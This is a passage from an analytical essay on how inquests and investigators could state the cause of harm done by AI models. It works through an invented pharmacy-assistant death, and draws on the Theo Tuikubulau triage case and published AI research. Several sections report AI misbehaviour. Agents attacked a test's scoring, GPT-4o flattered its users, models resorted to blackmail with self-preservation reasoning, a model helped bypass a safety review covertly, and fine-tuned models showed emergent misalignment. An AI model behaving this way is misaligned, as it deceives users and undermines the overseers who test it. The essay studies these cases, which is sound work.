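Some of the review's causal wording would suit an inquest. The seventh question is whether the test "contributed", which allows for other causes. The reviewers also noted that the agents who first departed from their instructions had usually received impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. This records a relevant fact about the designers' work without suggesting that they were at fault.

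Elsewhere the review uses words that a coroner would have to treat more carefully. Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents "believed" things about how the test would be scored, and that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning more about the scoring. "Seemed" is a fair qualification, and they had pages of written reasoning to support it. In a neutral record, they could instead have written that the agents' reasoning repeatedly referred to the scoring.

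OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, describes an internal research prototype as the model that "primarily drove this incident". The phrase distinguishes this model from others that contributed less, but it also presents the model as the main actor and omits the people who set it to work. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the report, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) as of security. "Failure" is a frank word for a company to use about its own work, though an ordinary inquest could not use it. "A failure of alignment" also does not identify what anyone did or left undone.

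OpenAI also traced the agents' behaviour to its research environment in May, more than a month before the period the reviewers could examine. The questions agreed for the review excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

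## When the cause is a learned policy

The origin of a behaviour is much easier to find when people wrote the rules behind it. Ambulance services use software with such rules to grade emergency calls. In 2025 an inquest jury in Exeter heard that two of these systems had graded a child's symptoms differently.

### Two triage systems with written rules

Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. In the days before, his mother, Kayleigh Kenneford, had called both 999 and 111, the NHS helpline for urgent medical problems. In Devon, the two services used different software. Wiltshire (2026), the assistant coroner, recorded in her prevention report, *Theo Tuikubulau*, that Kenneford had described him as fighting for every breath, with lips that had turned "a little blue". That description led to category 1, the most urgent, in the 999 software (MPDS) and to category 2 in the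 111 software (NHS Pathways).

The BBC's *Boy could have reached hospital sooner* reports that an ambulance arrived 90 minutes after Kenneford first rang 111 on the last evening. A manager from the ambulance trust thought a category 1 call would probably have brought one in about 30 minutes, though he warned that this was hypothetical. The jury also heard that Theo would not have died if he had reached hospital sooner.

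The narrative conclusion was that Theo died from a streptococcal infection, "contributed to by missed opportunities to render earlier care and treatment". "Missed opportunities" is a judgmental phrase by the Chief Coroner's standards, and the sentence does not mention software. The jury did consider the categorisation of the ambulance calls a cause. BBC's *Missed chances to prevent boy's sepsis death* lists it among the contributing factors the jury found, and Minchin (2025), in *'Missed opportunities' to treat boy*, gives the differences between 111 and 999 categorisations as one of three missed opportunities. But a reader has to go to the prevention report to learn which systems disagreed, and over what.

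NHS England, which develops Pathways, had explained to Wiltshire in September 2025 that MPDS treated a child's breathing as ineffective if the caller volunteered that the child's lips had turned blue. It said Pathways did not ask about blue lips, so that sign did not trigger category 1.

The explanation later changed. In March, NHS England (2026) wrote that neither system needed altering, because both would give the highest category to a child who was fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness. Wiltshire asked how that could be right, since the inquest had heard that both systems had triaged Theo correctly but reached different outcomes. In June, NHS England (2026) replied that it had asked both providers to run a test call. Each call produced category 1 if the call handler recorded the child as not fully conscious. If the handler recorded a conscious child who was fighting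 for breath, Pathways prompted a few more questions and could still end at category 2.

The suspected cause had shifted from a question missing from the software to an answer that a call handler may have recorded. The two explanations reflect on different people, so it matters which is right. Both are easy to check because Pathways is a set of written questions with a fixed next step for every answer. The same answers always lead to the same category, so one test call per system was informative.

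The pharmacy assistant has no list of questions to inspect, so its developer cannot point to the place where the model should have asked why her doctor stopped the tablets. A single test message proves little because the model might reply differently to the next one.

### Four levels at which to state the cause

An investigator can still state what caused the reply at four levels. In the following table, the developer updated the model in March, some months before the patient's death.

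| Level | Neutral wording | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The assistant generated an instruction to restart the tablets. | The chat log |
| Tendency | The model generated that instruction in 12 of 200 reruns of her message. | A preserved copy of the model, with Saturday's settings |
| Training | The developer's March update made the instruction more frequent. | The previous version, or the training records |
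| Release | The developer released the update without testing it on questions about stopped medicines. | Test results, approvals and staff evidence |

The output shows only what happened on the Saturday, while the tendency shows that it could happen again. If a thousand customers sent the same message, about 60 would get the same instruction. The training explains why the tendency is stronger in this model than in an earlier one, and the release explains how a model with that tendency came to be answering patients.

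The later rows also come closer to describing somebody's choice. The first two rows mention no person. The training sentence mentions the developer, which was presumably trying to improve something else when it made the update. The release sentence concerns people at the company deciding whether to sell a finished model. "Without testing it" states a fact, but most readers will infer that the developer should have tested the model, just as they infer from "did not seek advice" that the registrar should have sought it.

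Ezell and colleagues arrange the causes of AI agent incidents in a similar chain, from system factors such as training data, through the circumstances of use, to "cognitive errors" in what the agent observed, understood or decided. The last category is useful to engineers, but recording such an error means using verbs like "understood" and "decided", which a log seldom supports. A measured tendency occupies much the same place in the chain and can be recorded without those verbs.

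### Rerunning the patient's message

A rerun gives the preserved system the incident's inputs many times to measure how often it repeats the behaviour. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to find causes. They kept a model's written reasoning up to a chosen sentence, generated many continuations, and measured whether the sentence made a difference. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether they did so, and a coroner who had quoted one of those sentences as the reason would probably have been wrong.

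Reruns become more informative when the investigator edits the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) built a system in which one AI model investigates another this way. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled Gemma. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

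Reruns can test whether a different message would have changed the reply, which the pharmacy log could not show. Suppose an expert adds one sentence about the earlier bleed to the patient's message, and the instruction to restart appears in 1 of 200 reruns instead of 12. Mentioning the bleed would then probably have changed the reply, so the coroner could record that her message did not mention it. For balance, the coroner should also record that the assistant did not ask about it.

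The expert could test the chain's page of instructions in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues traced one model's help with covertly bypassing a safety review to a line in its system prompt that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". If the pharmacy assistant gave the dangerous advice far less often without the request for clear and friendly answers, that request, which the chain wrote, would also be a cause.

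Karvonen and colleagues caution that many of the explanations their system produced are probably partly wrong or miss something important. Some behaviour also changes with trivial rewording, for no identifiable reason, so an investigator should try several versions of an edit before drawing a conclusion. Edited reruns can show only how the model responds to its input, not why training led it to respond that way.

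### Comparing the new version with the old one

To find out whether the March update mattered, the expert can send the same message to the version before it. Suppose the released version gives the dangerous instruction in 12 of 200 reruns (p1 = 0.06) and the previous version in 3 of 200 (p0 = 0.015). The share of such replies that the earlier rate does not account for is called the excess fraction:

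(p1 − p0) / p1 = (0.06 − 0.015) / 0.06 = 0.75

The old version would have produced about 3 of every 12 dangerous replies anyway, and the other 9 came with the update. If nothing distinguishes the patient's reply from the other 11, there is a 75 per cent chance that it was one of those 9. The same calculation gave the one-in-three chance for the patients whose treatment came late. Here the result is well above a half because the rate of dangerous replies has quadrupled.

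The figure depends on the reruns reproducing Saturday's conditions, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and anything the assistant looked up. The two versions must also differ only in the update. If the chain had rewritten its instructions in the same month, the expert would need to give both versions the same instructions. Finally, the reruns must be independent, so the assistant must not carry anything over from one to the next.

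The formula also makes the cautious assumption that the new version would have given the instruction on every occasion when the old version would have. If the update prevented some dangerous replies while creating others, more than 9 of the 12 would be due to it. Someone could even argue for 98.5 per cent, because a fresh reply from the old version would have been safe that often. Nobody can observe what the old version would have produced on that Saturday, so 0.75 is best read as the lowest figure that these two rates allow.

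The rates are uncertain because 12 and 3 are small numbers. A standard 95 per cent interval for the excess fraction runs from about 0.13 to about 0.93. There is roughly an 85 per cent chance that the true fraction is above 0.5, and averaging over the uncertainty lowers the estimate to about 0.7. That is still more likely than not, but if the old version had given 6 dangerous replies instead of 3, the excess fraction would have been exactly 0.5 and the coroner could not have made the finding.

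Unlike a hospital delay, a model's reply can easily be repeated. If the expert ran each version 20,000 times and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.78. But if the reruns used the wrong settings for Saturday, running more of them would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

Even if the 0.75 were reliable, the update might not belong on the Record of Inquest. Earlier, the coroner was 80 per cent sure that the reply led the patient to take the tablets and 70 per cent sure that the tablets contributed to the bleed, which makes 56 per cent for both. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 42 per cent for the chain that starts with the update. On those figures, the reply probably contributed to her death in the sense that a coroner needs, but the update probably did not. If the coroner were 90 per cent sure of each earlier link, the result would be about 61 per cent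 and the update could be recorded.

Given its remarks in the Bibby and Johns cases, the High Court might still object that these are statistics. But the expert would use the patient's own message and the instructions in force that day, so the figures would be much more specific to her than a survival rate among hospital patients. No court appears to have considered evidence of this kind, so it is uncertain how much weight it would carry at an inquest.

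### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

Comparing versions of a model can link harm to an update but not to any particular part of it, and developers often change many things at once. OpenAI had this difficulty with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The company wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback", which gives a cause in training and criticises the people who chose it, but doesn't identify what anyone changed. Willison (2025), a software developer, called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred a longer one on 2 May, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails.

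The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes changes to the reward signals, which score the model's answers during training. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings "likely" amplified the shift. The company also saw the memory feature make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

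The finding about the update is convincing, because the behaviour became noticeably worse with the new version and OpenAI restored the old one to get rid of it. The finding about the thumbs-up signal is weaker, because OpenAI published no rates and did not report retraining the model without that signal. A coroner could accept "likely" if a witness gave reasons for it, but OpenAI's phrase for the changes as a group, "may have played a part", describes only a possible cause.

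Most of OpenAI's passage on training would pass as neutral. The company identifies a signal, explains what sort of answer it favoured, and describes how the behaviour changed. It then calls its decision to release the update "the wrong call", which an ordinary inquest could not do. A neutral account would omit those words, but it would still have to say that some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and that it went ahead because its other tests and a small trial with users looked good. Readers could then judge the decision for themselves. They could also see that the company had some evidence for releasing the update, which "the wrong call" does not convey.

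OpenAI deserves credit for its candour, but it was describing a product fault it had already reversed. A company expecting a claim over a patient's death would be less likely to volunteer a similar statement.

A year later, OpenAI traced a much sillier habit to its cause, with better evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

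That could have been the effect of the personality's instructions alone, so OpenAI examined the reward signal for the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Mentions of goblins had also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. The company concluded that the habit had spread from one kind of training to the model's general behaviour.

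This is a good causal account, although OpenAI again did not report retraining the model without the signal. The sentence "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" has a plain subject and verb, but the word "unknowingly" is a flaw. It is a claim about what people at the company knew, and it happens to excuse them. The claim is probably true, and little depends on it when the subject is goblins. In a record of a death, the coroner would need evidence for it or would have to leave it out.

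### Training on an unrelated subject

The connection between a harmful tendency and its cause can be much stranger than the obvious one between flattery and thumbs-up ratings. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports one such connection, found by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation.

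The resulting model wrote insecure code, as Betley and colleagues expected. It also answered questions unrelated to programming by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving violent advice. Across a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

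Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models, which allowed them to identify the cause. A model trained in much the same way on secure code did not show similar behaviour. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. "Training on insecure code" is therefore too loose a description of the cause. The harm came from training on flawed answers to people who had not asked for flaws, and the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind those answers was what mattered.

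The tendency behind the pharmacy reply could have come from training even if an investigator finds no bad medical advice in the developer's training data. Reading the data may not help even when the investigator has found the right part of it. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any that contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

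*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work had implied. A misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but this depended largely on how long the example answers were. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer who reported that a little extra training had removed a tendency might therefore be describing an artifact of the test.

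In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ considerably in what they did wrong. They also point out that published rates depend on the questions, the model judging the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. For the pharmacy case, this is a good reason to count instructions to restart the tablets, which a pharmacist can recognise, rather than "misaligned replies".

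Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues describe competing explanations: that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, that the model picks up the intent its examples imply, or that the training process itself causes the effect. A coroner would not have to choose among these explanations to record the training as a cause. The High Court did not require a medical cause of death before the Bibby jury could consider the ambulance delay. Similarly, a controlled comparison can show that certain training produced a tendency before anyone understands the mechanism.

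The cause may also lie with more than one company. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If the pharmacy chain had fine-tuned the licensed model on its own customer service chats, the dangerous tendency might have depended both on those chats and on what the developer had done earlier, and a record that named only the pharmacy chain would then be incomplete.

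Findings like these weaken the link between causing a tendency and being at fault for it, since hardly anyone would have expected insecure code to produce violent advice. That excuse is weaker for a developer who fine-tunes a model today, who can read the results Betley and colleagues first released in February 2025. The sentence "the developer trained the model on insecure code" is as neutral as before, but readers who know the research will take it as a stronger criticism.

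### Retraining without the suspected ingredient

Betley and colleagues could train comparison models because fine-tuning on 6,000 examples takes little compute. Retraining a commercial model from scratch to see what happens without one ingredient takes far more. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as typically requiring too much compute. It adds that the same data can produce different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order.

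Suppose the developer retrains the pharmacy model without the suspect reward signal, and the new model never tells the patient to restart. The signal may have caused the tendency, or the new model may lack it by chance. To find out, the developer would have to train several models with the signal and several without, then compare them.

The number of retraining runs an investigation would need depends on how much the results vary by chance. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this by repeatedly training small models on different parts of a dataset. For an image classifier, randomness between training runs produced about 3.4 times as much variance as the choice of data did. For two language models, BERT and GPT-2, it produced only 0.19 and 0.39 times as much. That is encouraging for language models, but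 both of these are tiny and several years old, and the ratio may not be the same for a rare reply from a modern assistant.

The computation required rises quickly when investigators test individual examples. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 by retraining the smallest version of GPT-2 without each one in turn. Each round required 51 models, including one trained on all the data, and the researchers ran 50 rounds to average out randomness, so they trained 2,550 models in total. A coroner would not order retraining on that scale. Retraining is realistic mainly when the suspected cause lies in a short final stage, such as fine-tuning by a deployer.

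### Tracing influential training data

Researchers therefore try to estimate, without retraining the model, which examples mattered. In one common approach, they calculate how each training example would shift the model's weights and what shift would make the harmful output more likely. An example gets a high score if the two shifts are in similar directions.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried this on emergent misalignment, where the answer is already known. They collected harmful answers from two models that others had trained on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples against those answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 per cent of the time for the Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for the Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a perfect method would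 give 100.

The method found a real connection between flawed code and harmful answers on other subjects, but it would still be poor evidence against a particular example. In about four of every ten pairs for the Qwen model, the harmless example got the higher score. An investigator who did not already know which examples were insecure could easily have blamed the wrong ones.

The scores work better for groups. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of a large public training set that aligned most closely with unsafe answers, and trained several models on the rest. This cut the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22 per cent. The retraining provides evidence that the removed data had an effect, while the scores alone are only evidence of similarity. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing, which few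 people would have picked out as dangerous.

There is also some doubt about what more elaborate tracing methods measure. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews research showing that influence functions, a standard technique, can track something other than the result of retraining the model without a given example. A witness who told an inquest that an example "influenced" a reply would have to explain whether they meant the result of such retraining or what the influence function tracks.

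Dehghantanha and Homayoun sensibly advise investigators to treat tracing results as indicators, not automatic proof of causation. Yet in their invented case of a financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the developer traces the behaviour to tampered training examples and reports this with high confidence. That confidence would be justified if the developer had confirmed the link by retraining without those examples. With tracing alone, a coroner should probably treat the examples as a possible cause and look for stronger evidence.

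### Looking inside the model

Another source of evidence is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its outputs. An expert might hope to find the reason for the pharmacy model's reply by examining its internal activity as it processed the patient's message.

Current tools seem unlikely to supply that. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools did not improve its predictions, though all three had been useful in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted quirks. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for statements that the feature caused the behaviour, they found one for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change it. A coroner would learn more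 by making the edit and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

Interpretability gives much stronger evidence when researchers change a model's internal activity instead of just reading it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment on a small part of that activity, which the researchers associate with a persona. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When the researchers removed that part of the activity throughout the fine-tuning, none were. When they added it to an untouched model, that model began to give misaligned answers.

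That is about as good as causal evidence gets for a learned policy, because removing the suspected cause prevented the effect and adding it produced the effect. It establishes a mechanism inside the model, between the training and the tendency. A coroner might use it the way they would use a pathologist's evidence, to support a finding that the fine-tuning caused the behaviour. It would be a poor entry on the Record by itself, because "A persona in the model gave the advice" would mislead nearly every reader and leave out the company that did the training.

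### Whether an investigation can stop at the tendency

Because the methods for studying training are so expensive and uncertain, an investigator could reasonably stop at identifying the model's tendency, just as inquests don't usually cover why a driver had a habit of speeding. Anyone with a preserved copy of the model can measure the tendency for a few dollars, and others can repeat the test. The pharmacy chain could act on the result the same day by switching the pharmacist's check back on. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update before it had worked out which reward signal was to blame.

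OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, and they became more common again in the new model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Withdrawing a version or switching off a feature removes a tendency from one product, but whatever produced it may already be in the next. With goblins that is merely annoying, but the developer of the pharmacy model probably supplies other companies whose customers also take medicines and could be harmed.

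Theo Tuikubulau's case supports the same conclusion. If Wiltshire had accepted the software's category 2 result as a sufficient explanation, nobody would have examined how call handlers record a child who is drifting in and out of consciousness. Her further questions led NHS England to promise the 111 and 999 services advice on this.

Stopping at the tendency also treats the two companies unevenly. The record would show that people at the chain switched off a check, but would describe the developer's part as a property of the model. A reader might conclude that only the chain had done anything. The comparison with a speeding driver fails for the same reason, since no company made, tested and sold the driver's habits.

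The investigator can correct this without solving the problem of training, because the facts of the release are often easier to establish. The date the developer released the new version is a simple fact, and its records should show whether it tested that version on questions about stopped medicines. The coroner can work out whether a test would have helped. If each test conversation had the same 6 per cent chance of producing the dangerous instruction, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 50 conversations. The coroner would still need evidence that the developer would have noticed and held the update back, and its response to similar results in the past would be a fair guide.

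The view that investigators can stop at the tendency is therefore right about many final records and wrong about most investigations. An investigator should look for the cause in training, at least by comparing versions, and should record it if it is probable. Otherwise the account can give the measured tendency, say who released the model, and admit what remains unknown. For the pharmacy death, it might read:

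> The developer released a new version of the model in March. In reruns of the patient's message, that version generated the instruction to restart in 12 of 200 replies, compared with 3 of 200 from the previous version. The evidence did not establish which part of the training caused the increase.

If an ordinary inquest had the 42 per cent figure, the coroner could announce all of this in court as findings of fact but would normally leave it off the form. A company or regulator with its own record of AI incidents could print it directly below the neutral narrative.

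## Whether a cause can be stated apart from blame

An investigator who writes that "the developer released a new version of the model in March" has decided that the release belongs in the account of the patient's death. The account is neutral only if the investigator could decide this without first deciding that the developer did wrong. Formal definitions of cause and blame suggest this is possible, but experiments on how people pick out causes suggest it is difficult.

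### Separate definitions of cause and blame

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) starts from counterfactual dependence, the idea that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when there was more than enough to produce the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test no vote caused the victory. The paper therefore also counts something as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after certain other changes to the facts. If five voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and each of the winner's remaining votes would have been decisive.

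A further condition excludes events that would have caused the outcome but came too late. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but his throw is not a cause because his rock never hit the bottle.

A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

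For the pharmacy death, suppose that the patient would not have taken the tablets without the assistant's reply, and that a pharmacist's check would have stopped the reply from reaching her. Changing either the reply or the missing check alone would have prevented the death, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. Suppose instead that the chain's website had an out-of-date page telling patients to restart, that she read both it and the reply, and that either alone would have persuaded her. Someone would have to remove the page before her death depended on the reply, so k is 1 and the reply and the page each have a responsibility of 1/2.

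| Case | k | Responsibility of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply and missing check, both necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply and web page, either one enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Eleven votes in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

These figures are not shares of liability, because they need not add up to one. If two companies each had a figure of 1, a judge could not use those figures to divide £100,000 in damages between them. Even when the figures add up to one, a court may ignore them. Chockler and Halpern point out that if two rocks hit the bottle together and either was enough to break it, each thrower's figure is 1/2, yet under a common American rule the owner could recover the full price from whichever thrower can pay.

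The degree of blame also depends on what someone believed before acting. It is the average of their degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how probable they thought each one was. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

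Now suppose that, before the March release, the developer of the pharmacy model put the probability of the harmful case, in which the new version leads to a death like this one, at 0.1. Its responsibility would be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame for releasing the version is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

Suppose instead that the developer first ran a test, saw the model tell several patients to restart stopped medicines, raised its estimate to 0.6 and released the version anyway. Its degree of blame is now 0.6, but the causal facts are the same. The same model generates the same reply on the Saturday, no pharmacist reads it, and the patient takes the tablets. The release still has a responsibility of 1, and a coroner could write the same account of how she died.

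Chockler and Halpern make a good argument that cause and blame are different, although they define "blame" narrowly. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter to a moral judgment.

### Whether ignorance excuses the developer

By this calculation, a developer who tests a model and finds a problem is six times as much to blame as one who never looks. That would reward companies for not testing.

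Chockler and Halpern give a similar example, in which a doctor's patient dies of a drug's side effects. The drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, but the doctor doesn't know this, so his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature documents the danger, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. If the calculation uses the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high.

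The same reply works against the developer. If it should have run the test, and the test would have given the same result, its degree of blame is 0.6 whether or not it ran the test. But saying that it should have run the test means judging it against a standard of care, which an ordinary inquest is not allowed to do. The coroner can still record that the developer ran no test, and a civil court can decide whether it should have.

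A calculation could also use what the developer believed after the death, when the developer would think the harmful case far more likely. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant to responsibility. The same causal facts can therefore support a degree of blame of 0.1, 0.6 or nearly 1. A coroner can leave that choice to another court without omitting anything from the account of how the patient died.

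### How breaking a norm affects judgments of cause

These definitions show that someone could keep cause and blame apart, but much of the evidence from psychology suggests that people don't.

In *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read a story about John, who hits another car while driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. In one version he is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other he wants to hide a vial of cocaine. Every story included one other cause, which was spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored the sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". John's reason for speeding had no effect on how the cars collided, but 69 of the 87 students who read about the cocaine named him as the primary cause, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present.

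In a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a professor and an administrative assistant who both take pens from a receptionist's desk. Assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and there are no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a later version in which professors were also allowed to take pens, and people were less inclined to call the professor the cause.

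Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule can make people see someone as more or less of a cause, depending on how the causes combine. They wrote four stories about two people, Billy and Suzy. In one, both enter a room and set off a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector needs two people or only one, and Billy either has permission to be there or does not. They asked 426 people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that Billy caused the outcome. When both people were necessary, the average was 5.61 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.37 if he had not. When either was enough, breaking the rule lowered the average from 4.18 to 3.25. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with events that were merely unlikely.

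Their explanation is that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal alternatives come to mind more easily. In their model, C is how normal the factor is and A is how normal the other factor is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of the factor as a cause is:

- CA − C + 1, if both factors were necessary
- C, if either was enough

If factor A has a normality of 0.8, lowering the other factor's normality from 0.9 to 0.2 raises that other factor's causal strength from 0.82 to 0.96 when both were necessary, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2 when either was enough. Chockler and Halpern's figures would stay at 1 when both were necessary and 1/2 when either was enough, whatever rules anyone broke.

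The pharmacy death required both the reply and the missing check. If company policy forbade the employee to switch off the check, people would probably see switching it off as more of a cause than if the policy allowed it, and they might see the reply as less of one. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) found that one person's rule-breaking makes another person's contribution seem smaller. In the motion detector story, people considered Suzy less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be in the room, provided that the detector needed both of them.

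Knowledge has a similar effect. Elizabeth Gilbert, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research in which people rated someone called Julia as more of a cause if she had known something relevant beforehand. When she had that knowledge, participants could think of ways for her to prevent the outcome that were more within her control. A jury that heard about the developer's bad test result might therefore see the release as more of a cause, although by Chockler and Halpern's definitions only the blame would have changed.

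Researchers disagree about why this happens. Alicke thinks people want to blame someone and choose a cause to match. If so, the effect is a bias, and a coroner who has to give reasons might resist it. But a wish to blame Billy does not easily explain why breaking a rule lowered his causal rating when either person's action alone was enough to cause the outcome. If Icard and colleagues are right, the effect comes from how people ordinarily think about causes, and even a coroner with no wish to blame anyone could be subject to it.

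### Verbs that describe an act

The word "cause" may itself make it harder to state a cause without blame. Schwenkler and Sievers argue in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm* that people often use the word to assign responsibility, and that more specific verbs can describe the same events without doing so.

In one experiment, Alex and Benni each inject a mouse with 10 millilitres of a chemical that is lethal at 20 millilitres. One of them is following instructions, while the other was supposed to inject an antidote but secretly used the poison instead. Average agreement that Alex "caused the mouse to die" was 3.58 on a seven-point scale when she followed instructions and 5.83 when she disobeyed them. For "killed the mouse", the averages were 3.65 and 5.80. For "injected the mouse" with the chemical, they were 6.00 and 5.56, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found the same contrast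 between causing the receptionist's problem and taking a pen.

The experiments were not large enough to rule out a small effect on the specific verbs. In the pen experiment, the researchers excluded 55 of the 126 participants for failing a comprehension check.

Still, the findings support the choice of verbs in the neutral narrative of the pharmacy death. In that account the assistant "generated" an instruction, the pharmacy "switched off" the checks and the patient "took" the tablets. The only general causal phrase, "contributed to", connects the tablets to the bleed, and tablets cannot be blamed. Schwenkler and Sievers did not test "contributed to", but "the pharmacy contributed to her death" would probably affect readers much as "caused" would.

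### Listing contributions without picking one

Someone defending the inquest could reply that Alicke's students had to name a single primary cause in these experiments, whereas a coroner writing a narrative can list several contributions without ranking them.

Alicke's own results support this reply. He also asked the students to rate, from 0 to 10, how far John was a cause of the accident. The average was 5.70 when John was hiding the present and 6.50 when he was hiding cocaine. That difference is modest, but the share of students who named him as the primary cause rose from 49 to 79 per cent. John's motive seems to matter much less when people can acknowledge several causes.

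But someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Icard and colleagues give the example of a forest fire started by a lit match. The fire also needed oxygen, but people don't ordinarily call the oxygen a cause, because it is always there. Omissions are harder to choose between. No pharmacist read the assistant's reply, but neither did the patient's sister, her doctor or the nurse next door, and any of them might have stopped her. If each of them would have, Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each omission a responsibility of 1. The coroner mentions only the pharmacist because of a norm that checking replies was the pharmacist's job.

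The coroner could try to rely only on what usually happened. The check was normally on and that weekend it was off, which is a plain fact about the chain's settings. This works for the invented case, but it would fail if the chain had never had a check. Nothing unusual would have happened that weekend, so the account would omit the missing check, even though the chain's arrangements would have been worse. To include it, the coroner would have to compare the chain with other pharmacies or with professional guidance, and so would be using somebody's standard of what a pharmacy ought to do.

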